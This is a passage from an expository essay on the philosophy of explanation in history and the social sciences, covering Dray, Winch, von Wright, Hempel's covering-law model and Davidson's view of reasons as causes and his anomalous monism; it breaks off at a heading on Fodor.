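So far, a defender of covering laws could agree with Dray and add that the explanation still relies on an unstated law. *Dray on Rational Explanation* (1966) sets out the two forms of argument, which differ in one step. Carl Hempel, the best-known defender of the covering-law model, has the historian assume that any rational agent in a situation of kind C will probably do x, whereas Dray has her assume that x is the thing to do in such a situation. Suppose a researcher finds ten other rulers who were in Louis's position and shared his aims and beliefs, and nine of them kept their armies where they were. That is strong evidence against a claim about what such rulers will probably do, but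 it does not refute the claim about what it made sense for them to do, because the nine may have been timid or stupid. Dray grants that many exceptions should make us doubt a principle, but they do not force us to give it up, and if we keep it, we can use it to explain the rulers who did act on it.

It can be unclear which of the two claims a historian is making. Trevelyan writes that, given the smoke of London, it was no wonder that William, who was by then king of England and had weak lungs, lived at Hampton Court when he could. This may mean that anyone with weak lungs would have done so, or that any sensible person would have. Dray thinks the explanation can be satisfactory on either reading, and that only Trevelyan could tell us which he meant.

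Exceptions also matter to Frazer's argument in *Respect for Subjects in the Ethics of Causal and Interpretive Social Explanation*. If a particle fails to behave like others of its kind, current physics probably can't explain why. But a woman who votes against the party that people of her religion and background usually support can generally tell us why. Frazer also makes the moral argument that explaining people by their reasons directly respects them as persons, while a purely causal explanation does not, though it need not be disrespectful. This is a good reason to ask the woman why she voted as she did, but it has no bearing on whether her reasons are also causes.

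Dray's account fits the calculation in Trevelyan's story better than it fits the rest. Trevelyan also says that Louis was annoyed with James, who had just refused his help. The annoyance may well have made Louis more willing to abandon James, but it did not make withdrawing the troops a better way to conquer Europe. It seems to have pushed Louis towards the decision without being one of his reasons for it. Hempel also objected to Dray's account of the calculation, because showing what it was reasonable for Louis to do does not show why he did it.

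### Winch: what counts as the same action

Dray's historian already knows that Louis withdrew his troops and asks why. The British philosopher Peter Winch argued in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958) that we need to know a people's rules even to say what they are doing. A man who marks a cross on a piece of paper and drops it into a box has voted only if there is an election, with rules about who may vote and how. In a society that had never heard of elections, he could make the same movements without voting.

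A botanist can decide which features put two plants in the same species, because plants don't classify themselves. A sociologist of religion doesn't have this freedom. Winch uses the parable in which a Pharisee thanks God that he is better than other men, while a tax collector begs for mercy. To say whether both men are praying, the sociologist has to know what counts as prayer in their religion, which she can't learn by watching their lips.

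Winch's argument depends on a difference between following a rule and merely behaving in a regular way. Someone who follows a rule can make a mistake, as a voter does by marking two names where the rules allow one. When a planet departs from its predicted path, the mistake is the astronomer's. Ahlskog and D'Oro defend Winch on this basis against critics who think he believed in meanings as hidden objects in people's heads. They say the dispute is really about whether abiding by a norm differs from falling under a law of nature.

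Winch also criticised Weber for thinking that statistics can check an interpretation. A man who knows how often each word occurs in Chinese, he pointed out, does not thereby understand Chinese. An anthropologist who has misunderstood a ritual needs a better interpretation, not more figures. This argument is convincing when the question is what people are doing, but less so when we already know that and want to know why. Two men may vote under the same rules, one to keep his job and the other to please his wife, and we cannot learn from the rules which man has which motive. Weber wanted statistics on coins for questions about why people act.

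Frazer lists Winch among those who conclude that reasons have no causes, and that all social explanation must therefore be interpretive. The point about rules does not support that conclusion. Moving a piece of wood puts a king in check only because of the rules of chess, but something can still cause the player's hand to move it.

### Von Wright: intention and action

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright (1916–2003) tried to close this gap in *Explanation and Understanding* (1971). He explained actions by a pattern that goes back to Aristotle, the practical syllogism:

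1. A intends to bring about p.
2. A believes that he cannot bring about p unless he does a.
3. Therefore, A sets himself to do a.

A woodcutter intends to have a fire tonight and believes he can't have one unless he chops some wood, so he sets about chopping. Von Wright, quoted in *Explanation and understanding of human behavior* (1976), thought that this pattern of reasoning, the practical syllogism, does for history and the social sciences what the covering-law model does for the natural sciences.

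Von Wright then asked whether the intention could cause the action. Raatikainen, in *Explanation and Understanding Revisited*, explains that von Wright meant a "Humean" cause (after David Hume), which is logically independent of its effect. Striking a match is a Humean cause of a fire, because we can establish that someone struck the match without knowing whether anything burned. Von Wright thought that if intentions caused actions in this way, a general law would have to connect them, and the practical syllogism would really be a covering-law explanation. But he found no law among the syllogism's premises and argued that it does not presuppose one either.

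The philosopher A. I. Melden had already argued that an intention is not logically independent of the action. His reason, Schumann reports in *Von Wright's theory of action and the "Logical Connection Argument"*, was that we cannot even describe an intention without mentioning the action intended. Von Wright thought the argument needed to be stated better and based his own version on how we verify intentions and actions. We have to find out what the woodcutter intends and believes to establish that he is really setting himself to chop wood, and not just exercising his arms. But to find out whether he intends to have a fire and believes he must chop wood for it, we have to look at what he sets himself to do. If he sits by the window all day, although he is healthy and has neither forgotten nor changed his mind, we will stop saying that he intends to have a fire. Von Wright concluded that the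 connection between intention and action is conceptual, since we cannot verify either without the other.

Von Wright tested this with a hard case. A man who has resolved to kill a tyrant stands before him with a loaded revolver but does not shoot. Doctors find no paralysis, and the man insists that he never gave up his intention. Von Wright accepted that we need not call him a liar. The premises can therefore be true although the man does not act, and we can use the syllogism to show why an action had to follow from the intention only after the action has taken place. This is a serious concession, because it means we cannot use the syllogism to predict whether the man will shoot.

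How we find something out is also different from what it is. Even if we can check a man's intentions only by watching what he does, the intention may still be a separate thing that causes the action. *G. H. von Wright on Explanation and Understanding* (1990) concludes, against von Wright, that his pattern is a lawlike causal principle. It still finds promise in his idea that the intention, the belief and the action must be connected in a way we can understand.

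Stoutland, in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, objects that many actions are not means to an end. A woman who waves back at a friend across the street is responding to his wave and need not be trying to achieve anything. Stoutland once denied that reasons are causes, but now thinks they are causes of a kind that requires no law. For example, Klaus gives money to a beggar because he believes she is poor, although she may be rich. He would not have given her anything without this reason, so it produced his action. But it does not follow that he will give money to the next beggar he meets, even in the same circumstances. On this view, Dray can be right that historians need no laws even if reasons are causes, as Donald Davidson argued in 1963.

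### When the interpreter comes from another world

Some of the sharpest criticism of imaginative entry has come from philosophers who agree that understanding people is a distinct kind of task. The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer (1900–2002) denied that the meaning of a text depends on what its author intended. A reader of Plato mainly wants to understand the text's claims about justice, and may find that an argument has consequences that never occurred to Plato. The same is true of actions. Trevelyan calls Louis's decision the greatest mistake of his life. Louis could not have described it that way in the summer of 1688, so Trevelyan could not have reached this description by rethinking Louis's thoughts.

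Winch's work suggests another difficulty, which is that if actions get their meaning from the rules of a way of life, a modern historian cannot understand a medieval knight just by asking what she would have done in his place. At the battle of Crécy in 1346, according to the chronicler Froissart, the blind King John of Bohemia had his knights tie their horses to his and lead him into the fighting, where he died. A historian who imagines herself blind on a battlefield will conclude that she would have stayed in camp, which does not help her understand why John fought.

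The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that such cases do not rule out a role for perspective-taking. Gadamer's point shows that it cannot be historians' only method, since they also ask about things that nobody at the time had in mind, but they still have some use for it when they want to know what people were thinking. The knight's case shows that they need more information before they begin. Once the historian knows what a king owed to his allies and how much shame he would bring on himself by staying behind, she can see why John rode out. Retz, in *Empathy and History*, similarly concludes that history students have to work out the context in which people acted, because they cannot catch feelings from the dead as one might from a crowd.

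Dray explained how such imagining can start from the wrong place and still succeed. We always start from our own idea of what is reasonable, he said, and correct it wherever we have evidence that the other person thought differently. He thought the historian Herbert Butterfield went too far in advising colleagues to empty themselves in order to catch the outlook of people unlike them. Dray also defended the claim that we do not understand why someone acted until we can see how his reasons supported the act from where he stood. This holds however the historian got her information. He distinguished it from a claim about method that people often confuse with it, that we can only find out why someone acted by putting ourselves in his position, which may be false. Karsten Stueber has since argued that imagining ourselves in another's place helps to justify explanations as well as discover them.

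More information may not be enough to explain an action. Dray allows the historian to add any principle the agent held, however strange, just as Weber allowed an observer to take a hermit's values as given. But she must still be able to follow the agent's reasoning from those principles to the action. If she knows everything John believed and valued and still can't see how it gave him a reason to ride into battle, she can report what he did and perhaps predict what other knights would do, but she has not explained his action in Dray's sense.

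## The case that all explanation has one form

John Stuart Mill (1806–1873) and Carl Hempel (1905–1997) held that a historian who explains why King John rode into battle does the same kind of thing as a plumber who explains why a pipe burst. Each relies on facts about the circumstances and on general laws, which together give us reason to expect what happened.

Suppose the temperature in an unheated kitchen fell to ten degrees below zero one night, and the copper pipe under the sink was full of water and closed at both ends. Water freezes below zero and expands by about nine per cent, and copper pipes split when the pressure inside them gets too high. Anyone who knew all this in the evening could have predicted that the pipe would burst. A historian may similarly say that a revolution broke out because bread had doubled in price and the government had stopped paying its soldiers. According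 to Mill and Hempel, she is also assuming, perhaps without ever writing it down, that hungry people tend to riot and that unpaid soldiers tend not to stop them.

### From Mill's tides to Hempel's four conditions

Mill believed that thoughts and feelings cause actions, and that we can discover these causes by the same methods as physical ones. He did not expect exact predictions. Merrilee Salmon reports that he compared the study of people to the study of tides. Scientists know the main laws of the tides, but shorelines, the sea floor and the wind keep them from predicting the water level precisely, and the study of tides is still considered a science. Mill wanted researchers to look first for rough regularities in history, then explain those regularities by laws about how character develops, and explain those laws by general laws of the mind.

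Critics objected that people choose freely, so no law can cover what they do. Mill thought this objection rested on a mistake about how accurately any science can predict. Predictability does not rule out choice either. An honest woman's friends may be sure that she will return a lost purse, but she still chooses to return it.

In *The Function of General Laws in History* (1942), Hempel argued that general laws do much the same work in history as in the natural sciences. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, then set out the form of an explanation more exactly:

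C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ (statements of the circumstances)
L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ (general laws)
Therefore, E (a description of the event)

An explanation of this form has to meet four conditions:

1. E follows logically from the circumstances and the laws.
2. There is at least one general law, and E would not follow without it.
3. Observation or experiment could, at least in principle, test the explaining statements.
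4. The explaining statements are true.

In 1942 Hempel had required only that the evidence support the explaining statements reasonably well. Chemists once had decent evidence that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, so by that standard their explanation of fire would have been correct in 1750 but not by 1800. Hempel and Oppenheim preferred to say that such an explanation was never correct, although people once had good grounds for believing it.

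They also held that explanation and prediction have the same form and differ only in timing. We explain a burst pipe when we know that it burst and then supply the laws and circumstances, and we predict it when we have the laws and circumstances first and derive the burst from them. An explanation is therefore not fully adequate unless it could have served as a prediction.

Few explanations of human affairs come close to this standard. In the autumn of 1946, cotton prices in the United States fell so sharply that the exchanges in New York, New Orleans and Chicago had to suspend trading. Newspapers traced the fall to a speculator in New Orleans who feared he held too much cotton and began to sell, after which smaller speculators panicked and sold too. Hempel and Oppenheim point out that this account relies on some law of supply and demand, and on regularities in how people behave when trying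 to protect their money. They called the explanation incomplete because nobody could state these laws precisely.

Hempel called such an incomplete account an explanation sketch, which further research would have to fill in. He thought historians leave laws out either because they are too familiar to mention or because they are too hard to state. Dray quotes the philosopher Karl Popper's example of a familiar law. If we say that Poland could not prevent its partition in 1772 because Russia, Prussia and Austria were together too strong, we rely on the law that a hugely outnumbered army never beats one that is equally well armed and led.

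Often the best available law holds only for most people. *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (Hempel, 1962) therefore adds an inductive kind of explanation to the deductive kind. If nine out of ten unpaid regiments refuse to fire on a crowd, we have good reason to expect that a particular unpaid regiment will refuse, though we cannot deduce it.

### A common form without a common vocabulary

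The view that all explanation has one form does not require reducing people to cells or molecules. Mill thought the basic causes of human behaviour were probably mental. Hempel allowed that scientists might one day reduce beliefs and desires to something physical, but his account of explanation does not depend on it. "She was thirsty and thought there was water in the jug" can serve as a statement of circumstances, just as "the pipe was full of water" can.

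Reduction is one use of the same form, and it explains a law instead of an event. One of Hempel and Oppenheim's examples is the derivation of the gas law from the kinetic theory. One can therefore hold that all explanations have this form and still doubt that anyone will ever derive the laws of psychology from those of physiology.

Hempel and Oppenheim also answered several arguments that motives need their own form of explanation. A woodcutter chops wood because he wants a fire and believes chopping will get him one, and he has both the desire and the belief before he picks up the axe. Some people say that his goal, a warm kitchen, explains the chopping from the future, but he may cut his hand and never light the fire. It also does not matter that nobody can see a desire. Physicists cannot see the electric charges on two metal spheres that attract each other, but they can test for them indirectly.

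Laws could explain history even if every historical event is unique and what people do depends on their past, though others raise both points as objections. A law needs only some features of events to recur, and every burst pipe is also unique if we include all its details. The magnetism of a piece of iron depends on the magnetic fields it has already been in, and physicists have still found regularities in it.

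These replies show that motives can appear in a covering-law explanation, but not that there are laws connecting motives with actions. Hempel and Oppenheim also warned that it is easy to make up a motive after the event, and asked for some way to test whether the person really had it.

### Abel's neighbour

In *The operation called verstehen*, the American sociologist Theodore Abel (1948) tried to find out what people do when they "understand" an action. In one of his examples, the weather turns cold and a man sees his neighbour light a fire. He concludes that the neighbour felt cold and wanted to get warm.

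Abel divides this into three steps. The observer assumes that the cold made his neighbour feel chilly. He takes the fire to be a way of getting warm. He then connects the two by a rule he knows from his own life, that people who feel cold try to get warm. The rule makes the connection seem obvious, but it doesn't show that this is why the neighbour lit the fire, since he may have been burning old letters.

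As another example, suppose the records of a farming district show that fewer couples marry after a bad harvest. We understand this at once, because a bad harvest makes farmers anxious about money, and anxious people put off new commitments. But our evidence for the connection came from the records. If they had shown more weddings after bad harvests, we could have understood that just as easily, since two people can live more cheaply in one house than in two.

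Abel concluded that understanding supplies a familiar link between two facts but cannot test whether the link is real. It satisfies our curiosity and gives us hunches. He may have undervalued the hunches, because a motive suggests where a regularity should fail, as it does with Gresham's law. If worry about money delays weddings, farmers with savings should marry as usual after a bad harvest, though we would still have to count weddings to find out whether they do.

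### Finding a hypothesis and justifying it

Hempel put the same point more generally by distinguishing how people find a hypothesis from how they justify it. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene after he dozed by the fire and dreamed of a snake seizing its own tail. Other chemists accepted the ring because it fitted what they found when they replaced benzene's hydrogen atoms with other atoms. For Hempel, a historian who imagines herself in Louis XIV's place may likewise find an excellent hypothesis, but she still has to test it.

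Hempel and Oppenheim argue that empathy is neither necessary nor sufficient for explaining an action. A psychiatrist may be able to use general principles to explain and predict what a psychotic patient does without being able to imagine thinking as he does. And we may feel strong empathy with someone we have completely misjudged. Hempel and Oppenheim take an example from the philosopher Edgar Zilsel. If a town has been heavily bombed for months, we can understand its people becoming defiant as easily as losing heart, so we can't tell by empathy alone which has happened.

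Karsten Stueber, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accepts much of this but thinks empathy also plays a part in justification. A belief is a reason for an action only in combination with the agent's other beliefs and desires. A woman who believes it will rain has a reason to take her umbrella, unless she is going by car, has lent the umbrella to her sister, or likes getting wet. Nobody has managed to write a rule that picks out which of a person's many thoughts matter in a given situation, so Stueber concludes that we have to think the matter through as if we were that person. If he is right, the historian has to think as if she were Louis to judge whether his belief about a civil war could have been a reason for letting William go. She would still need evidence that he held the belief and acted on it.

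### Hempel's answer to Dray

Hempel's main complaint about Dray was not that he did without covering laws. It was that Dray's explanations fail to explain. To see why, take Louis's decision of 1688 again. Let C stand for the situation of a king with the aims and beliefs that Trevelyan attributed to Louis. If we fill in the two forms of argument that *Dray on Rational Explanation* compares, we get:

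| | Dray | Hempel |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Louis was in situation C. | Louis was in situation C. |
| Agent | (no statement) | Louis was a rational agent at the time. |
| Principle | In situation C, the thing to do is to let William go. | In situation C, any rational agent will probably let William go. |
| Conclusion | Therefore, Louis let William go. | Therefore, Louis let William go. |

Dray's principle is a norm, and Hempel objected that a norm can show only what Louis should have done. Someone with a bad toothache should see a dentist, but many people stay at home for weeks instead. So the norm alone cannot explain why a particular person went.

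Hempel filled the gap with the statement that Louis was rational, by which he meant disposed to take suitable means to his ends. This could be false, because Louis might have been drunk or ill that week. A historian can check it against other evidence, such as how Louis planned his earlier wars. Hempel also replaced the norm with a general law about what rational agents do. In the version above, the law includes the word "probably", so the conclusion does not strictly follow. The conclusion does follow in a later version, which *Explaining the Explainers* quotes from his 1965 book, because there any rational agent "will do x".

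The form also works for people who are not acting rationally. Merrilee Salmon notes that Hempel allowed other dispositions, such as a person's character or emotional make-up, to take the place of rationality. This helps with Louis's annoyance with James, which does not fit easily into Dray's account of calculation. A historian might say that Louis was proud, and that proud men tend to abandon friends who have refused their help.

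Hempel was right that something is missing from Dray's argument. But a follower of Dray can supply it by adding that Louis tended to do what he saw was the thing to do, without relying on a law about rational agents in general. Hempel himself once said that the missing statement was roughly of this kind. It is general in that it covers many of Louis's decisions, but it doesn't cover what any other king would do.

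### Is there a law about rational agents?

If we call people rational only when they do what suits their situation, then the law that rational agents in situation C will let William go is true by definition. No observation could count against it, so it would fail the third of Hempel and Oppenheim's own conditions. To avoid that, we need a separate test of rationality, such as whether someone usually plans well. But then the law will have exceptions, because people who usually plan well sometimes don't.

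Some rational choices also can't follow from a law of this kind. If two equally fast trains leave for Leeds at the same time, a rational woman may take either one. Her reasons explain why she took a train to Leeds but not why she took the one on platform four, and nobody could have predicted that choice from her being rational.

A defender of covering laws may try to remove exceptions by making the law more specific. If another king in situation C kept up his threats, perhaps he had a smaller army or more cautious ministers, so the law should apply only to kings with large armies and bold ministers. Dray pointed out that one can keep adding conditions until the law covers only Louis. No other case could then test it, and we would learn nothing from it about Louis that we did not already know.

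*Explaining the Explainers* gives the example of Thomas Becket, the worldly chancellor of Henry II of England, who took up a strict religious life after he became archbishop of Canterbury in 1162. It is hard to think of a law that implies this, since plenty of sensible archbishops went on living in comfort. People can also revise the policies they live by, which a law based on their earlier behaviour may miss. Hempel could reply that we do not fully understand why Becket changed, and that our explanation is only a sketch. This is consistent, but it means historians have hardly ever explained an action.

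In *Action Explanations Are Not Inherently Normative* (2008), Till Grüne-Yanoff defends the unity of explanation without assuming that people are rational. One of his cases is a psychological experiment with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The sides facing up showed A, B, 2 and 3. Subjects had to say which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with an A has an even number on its back. The right answer is A and 3, because an A on the back of the 3 would break the rule. He reports that most people chose only the A. We can explain this by supposing that they reason from "if A, then even" and "A" to "even", but don't reason from "not even" to "not A". This explanation refers to their reasoning without presenting it as good.

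Another case comes from southern Germany in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The share of mothers who never breastfed differed by up to 30 per cent between neighbouring regions, and more infants died where fewer mothers breastfed. Villagers could have noticed the difference, but most mothers seem to have just copied those around them. Social pressure explains a few cases, such as that of a woman from northern Germany who was threatened when she breastfed in Bavaria. Grüne-Yanoff finds no evidence that most of the others had weighed the decision.

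These cases count against the views in both columns of the table. We can explain what people do by their beliefs and aims without showing that it was the thing to do, and without appealing to a law about rational agents. Someone who agrees with Dray might say that copying one's neighbours is sensible when one knows little about infant health. That may be true of some of the mothers, but the explanation works even if copying wasn't sensible.

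### The flagpole and the bet

An argument can meet all four of Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions and still fail to explain anything. The best-known example, which philosophers usually credit to Sylvain Bromberger, is a flagpole. If a flagpole has height h and the sun stands at an angle α above the horizon, the length s of its shadow on level ground is

s = h / tan α

When the sun is about 27 degrees up, tan α is roughly 0.5, so a pole 10 metres high casts a shadow 20 metres long. The height of the pole, the position of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines explain the length of the shadow. But we can rearrange the equation:

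h = s · tan α

We can deduce that the pole is 10 metres high from its 20-metre shadow, the same angle and the same law of light. All the statements are true and testable, and the deduction depends on the law. Yet the pole is 10 metres high because somebody made it that height, not because its shadow is 20 metres long.

*Covering Law Explanation* classifies such cases as relevance problems, because we can often deduce a fact from others that do not explain it. The same problem arises with people. Suppose there were a law that kings with Louis's aims let William go only if they expect a civil war in England. A historian could then deduce that Louis expected one from his aims and his decision to let William go. These facts would be good evidence about his beliefs, but his decision didn't make him expect a civil war.

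The woodcutter who chops only to win a bet is an even harder case for Hempel. He wants firewood, believes that the stove is empty, and is rational. If rational people in his situation nearly always chop wood, then every line of Hempel's argument is true, and we would have good reason to expect him to chop. But the explanation is wrong, because he is chopping for the bet.

### Causes without stated laws

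The philosopher Michael Scriven described a man who knocks his desk with his knee, tips over a bottle of ink and stains the carpet. The man knows why the carpet is stained, even though he could not state a law about knees, desks and ink bottles that has no exceptions. He is surer that his knee caused the stain than he could be of any such law.

Hempel and Oppenheim had discussed a similar explanation, that a car turned over because a tyre blew out at high speed. They called it incomplete because nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone. But we can often explain what we could not have predicted. For example, paresis, a form of brain damage, develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in a minority of them. A doctor who knows that a patient has syphilis should not expect paresis, but if the patient develops it, the syphilis explains why.

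There may still be laws behind the spilled ink, perhaps laws of mechanics that the man has never learned. According to Merrilee Salmon, one of the main questions about Hempel's model is whether laws are part of an explanation or only support it. If they only support it, a historian can give a complete explanation without knowing them, just as the man with the ink can.

### Unity without covering laws

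Many philosophers gave up Hempel's model without concluding that history and physics explain in different ways. Wesley Salmon, for example, came to think that we explain an event by showing how its causes produced it. This account handles the flagpole case because the pole helps to produce the shadow, but not the reverse. If motives are causes, it also handles the case of the bet, since we can then say that the bet, not the empty stove, made the man chop.

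Historians can also keep using generalisations. *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Wolf?*, a blog post about Dray, points out that using a generalisation doesn't always commit one to the covering-law model. The rule that unpaid soldiers tend to mutiny can lead a historian to look at the army's accounts, even if the rule has many exceptions. If she finds that the regiments that were owed pay mutinied and the others did not, she has the same sort of evidence as a plumber who finds that only the unheated pipes burst.

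Hempel's distinction between finding an explanation and justifying it does not depend on covering laws either. The historian can be wrong that the soldiers mutinied over their pay, however she came to think so, and the accounts can show that she is wrong. Collingwood and Dray also wanted evidence, so they agree with Hempel on this point.

But the claim that all explanations cite causes is weaker than Hempel's, so it is compatible with more of his opponents' views. Merrilee Salmon expects those who reject laws of action on logical grounds, as Winch did, to raise much the same objection to causal accounts, because they deny that reasons are causes. Others could accept that Louis's belief caused his decision and still agree with Dray that we must see how the belief made the decision reasonable from Louis's point of view, a requirement that doesn't apply to explaining how frost burst the pipe.

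## Reasons as causes that cannot be reduced

The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) agreed with Mill that reasons are causes, and with Dray that they explain an action only if we can see what counted in favor of it. Jerry Fodor (1935–2017) and Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) held similar positions. All three believed that people consist only of physical matter, and that explanations by beliefs and goals cite causes or support predictions, as explanations in the natural sciences do. But they denied that anyone could translate these explanations into the language of physics.

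### What "because" adds

In the early 1960s, many philosophers were convinced that reasons could not be causes. According to the abstract of *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they thought that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not cite the decision as a cause of the kneeling. Davidson gets most of the credit in the abstract for overturning this consensus with his 1963 article "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", the first essay in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

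Davidson treats a reason as a belief and a goal, but he widens the goal to a "pro-attitude" towards actions of some kind. The pro-attitude may be a desire, a sense of duty, a principle or a passing urge, and the belief is that what the agent is doing is an action of that kind. The attitude need not be a considered judgement. A man may want all his life to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it would be worth doing.

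A reason explains an action only under some descriptions. Suppose Davidson flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly warns a prowler that someone is at home. He has done one thing, which we can describe in four ways. His wish for light explains why he flipped the switch, but not why he warned the prowler. Davidson thus keeps a weak version of Dray's point, since giving a reason always means identifying something the agent saw in favour of what he did.

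But someone can have a reason for an action and do it for a different reason. A man may want to lose weight and believe that running will help, but run because he hopes to meet a woman who runs in the same park. His wish to lose weight would justify the run just as well. Davidson argued that when we say someone runs *because* he wants to lose weight, and not merely that he runs *and* wants to lose weight, we are saying that the wish caused the run. The woodcutter who chops only to win a bet is the same kind of case.

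Davidson's opponents said that a reason explains an action by placing it in a familiar pattern. For example, we understand why a driver raises his arm when we learn that he is signalling a turn. Davidson agreed, but pointed out that the driver may know he ought to signal and yet raise his arm at that moment to wave to a friend. The pattern is then complete except for the connection between his reason for signalling and the movement. Davidson argued that we already understand the pattern of cause and effect, so anyone who thinks that reasons explain in some other way should say what it is. This is a challenge more than a proof, because somebody might describe another way.

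### Objections to reasons as causes

Melden objected that an intention is not logically independent of the action and so cannot cause it. Davidson replied that whether a statement is true by logic depends on how we describe the events. If a spark caused a fire, we can call the spark "the cause of the fire". It is then trivially true that the cause of the fire caused the fire, but the spark still caused it. Similarly, we can describe an action by mentioning the desire behind it, as when we call raising an arm "signalling", but the desire and the action are still separate things.

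Others objected that beliefs and desires are states, which may last for years, whereas a cause has to be an event. The woodcutter may have believed since breakfast that the stove was empty, so the belief alone cannot explain why he picked up the axe at noon. But engineers say that a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect that had been there for years. They assume that something also happened that day, such as a heavy load crossing the bridge, even if they never find out what. With actions, the event is often that the person notices something, as when the driver sees his turn coming and raises his arm.

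People also usually know their own reasons without looking for evidence, but they need evidence to know why a bridge collapsed. Davidson granted this difference but pointed out that people can be wrong about their reasons. A man who poisons Charles may sincerely believe he did it to spare Charles pain, when he actually did it to get Charles out of the way. If he had both motives and is mistaken about which one he acted on, there must be a fact he is mistaken about. On the causal view, that fact is which motive caused him to act.

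Hempel, whom Davidson counted as an early supporter of the causal view, would have asked for a law. Davidson agreed that every cause falls under some law, but like Scriven with his ink stain, he thought that we need not know the law. He added that the law need not use the words we use to describe the cause and effect. Suppose that a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. No law connects events reported on page 5 with events reported on page 13. There is probably no strict law about hurricanes and catastrophes either, since a law that predicted the damage exactly would have to describe air pressure, walls and roofs. Similarly, Louis's beliefs can have caused his decision even if there is no law about kings or rational agents, because the law that covers the case may mention only nerve cells or atoms.

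### The climber who lets go

In 1973 Davidson described a case that poses a problem for his own theory. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hand loosens, and the other man falls. The climber's desire and belief would justify letting go, and they caused his hand to open, but he did not let go intentionally.

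A similar case comes from Daniel Bennett. A man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The shooter wanted to kill the victim and caused his death by trying. David Armstrong suggested that an action is intentional only if events go roughly as the agent planned, which excludes this case because the shooter had not planned the stampede. The condition does not exclude the climber's case, because the rope slips and he is rid of the weight exactly as he had imagined. His case goes wrong earlier, in the way his thoughts cause his hand to move.

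Even if the climber's thoughts make him choose to let go, and this choice makes his hand open, he may not have let go intentionally. He may be so horrified at having chosen to kill his companion that his hand opens before he acts on the choice. Reasons must cause actions "in the right way", and Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out what that way is.

This concedes part of his opponents' case, because Davidson cannot define in terms of causes the difference between the climber who lets go on purpose, in light of his reason, and the one whose hand slips. But his argument about the two motives is unaffected, since a reason that did not help cause the action still does not explain it. If he is right, causation is necessary for a correct reason explanation but not sufficient.

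The failure also fits Davidson's view that there are no strict laws of human behaviour. Anyone who could state exactly which combinations of beliefs and desires, working in which way, always produce an intentional action would have found such a law.

### Three principles that seem to conflict

He set out his reasons in Davidson's *Mental Events*, a lecture that he published in 1970. It begins with three principles:

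1. Some mental events cause physical events, or have physical causes. People's decisions helped to sink the *Bismarck*, and an approaching ship causes a lookout to believe that a ship is approaching.
2. Where one event causes another, there is a strict law that covers them.
3. There are no strict laws by which we could predict and explain mental events.

A strict law has no exceptions or escape clauses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* explains that the first two principles imply that strict laws cover interactions between mental and physical events, while the third seems to rule out such laws.

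Davidson thought all three principles are true. One event causes another however we describe them, just as a man is his wife's husband whether we call him Mr Hill or the postman. But a law applies to events only under certain descriptions. Suppose the woodcutter notices that the stove is empty, and this causes his legs to move towards the shed. The second principle implies that a strict law covers these two events. The third implies that this law cannot be about noticing or anything else mental. So it must be a physical law, and it can cover the noticing only if the noticing also has a physical description. Any event with a physical description is a physical event, so the woodcutter's noticing is a physical event, presumably one in his brain. The same is true of every mental event that has a physical cause or effect.

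Davidson called this view anomalous monism. It is monism because there is only one kind of event, and anomalous because events described in mental terms do not fall under strict laws. Most philosophers who identified the mind with the brain expected to support their view with laws linking each kind of mental event to a kind of brain event. Davidson instead argued for the identity from the absence of such laws. On his view, we can know that the woodcutter's noticing is some brain event without knowing which one. Even someone who knew the entire physical history of the world might not be able to explain a single decision as a decision.

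Davidson held that the mental depends on the physical, in that two events exactly alike physically cannot differ mentally, a relation philosophers call supervenience. This dependence does not guarantee that mental descriptions can be translated into physical ones. In the language of arithmetic, two sentences with the same symbols in the same order cannot differ in truth, but the logician Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of that language picks out all the true sentences and no others. Davidson admitted that he had no comparable proof about the mind.

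### Rationality as the obstacle

Davidson thought that attempts to define beliefs by behaviour always fail, because beliefs lead to behaviour only in combination with other beliefs and desires. For example, we might say that a man believes there is life on Mars if he says "yes" when we ask him. But this works only if he also understands English, takes the sounds for a question and means to answer it, and adding each of these conditions to the definition brings in another mental term.

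He compared attributing beliefs with measuring length. If one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, then the first is longer than the third. If someone reported three rods that broke this rule, we would sooner doubt his ruler, or think that the rods had bent, than give up the rule, because without it we could not assign lengths to anything. Similarly, we can only work out what a man believes if we assume that his beliefs are mostly consistent and mostly true. If he calls the stove "empty" and then warms his hands at it, we may conclude that by "empty" he means that it needs no more wood. We can find mistakes and contradictions in what he thinks, but only if most of his other beliefs make sense.

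Physicists assume the rule about length, but they don't need to assume that a body makes sense. According to Davidson, this is why no strict law can connect brain states with beliefs. Suppose a physiologist finds that everyone in brain state B so far has believed that the stove was empty. Then she meets a man in state B whose words and actions fit together only if he thinks it is full. Davidson would have us attribute to him the belief that makes sense of what he says and does, and treat the supposed law as a rough rule with an exception.

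The physiologist might trust the scanner over the interpretation after ten thousand successes and say that this man is behaving oddly, just as people who once judged heat by touch learned to trust thermometers instead. Davidson answered that she would then have changed the subject, because she would no longer mean by "belief" what we mean. He conceded that no clear line separates changing the subject from saying something new about it, so she might sometimes be justified in siding with the scanner. But she could not do so every time, because she learned which state to call B by interpreting people.

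Davidson's argument excludes only strict laws. He accepted that there are useful rough generalisations about people, and he thought that most practical science consists of generalisations that we could make exact only by moving to another vocabulary. Weather forecasters, for example, have no strict laws about cool, cloudy days. Davidson thought psychology was special because it lacks strict laws for a different reason, which is that we can attribute beliefs to people only if we find them rational. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* lists the theory of *Verstehen* among the forerunners of anomalous monism, and the two are most alike in this requirement of rationality.

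### Fodor: coins, cheques and shells

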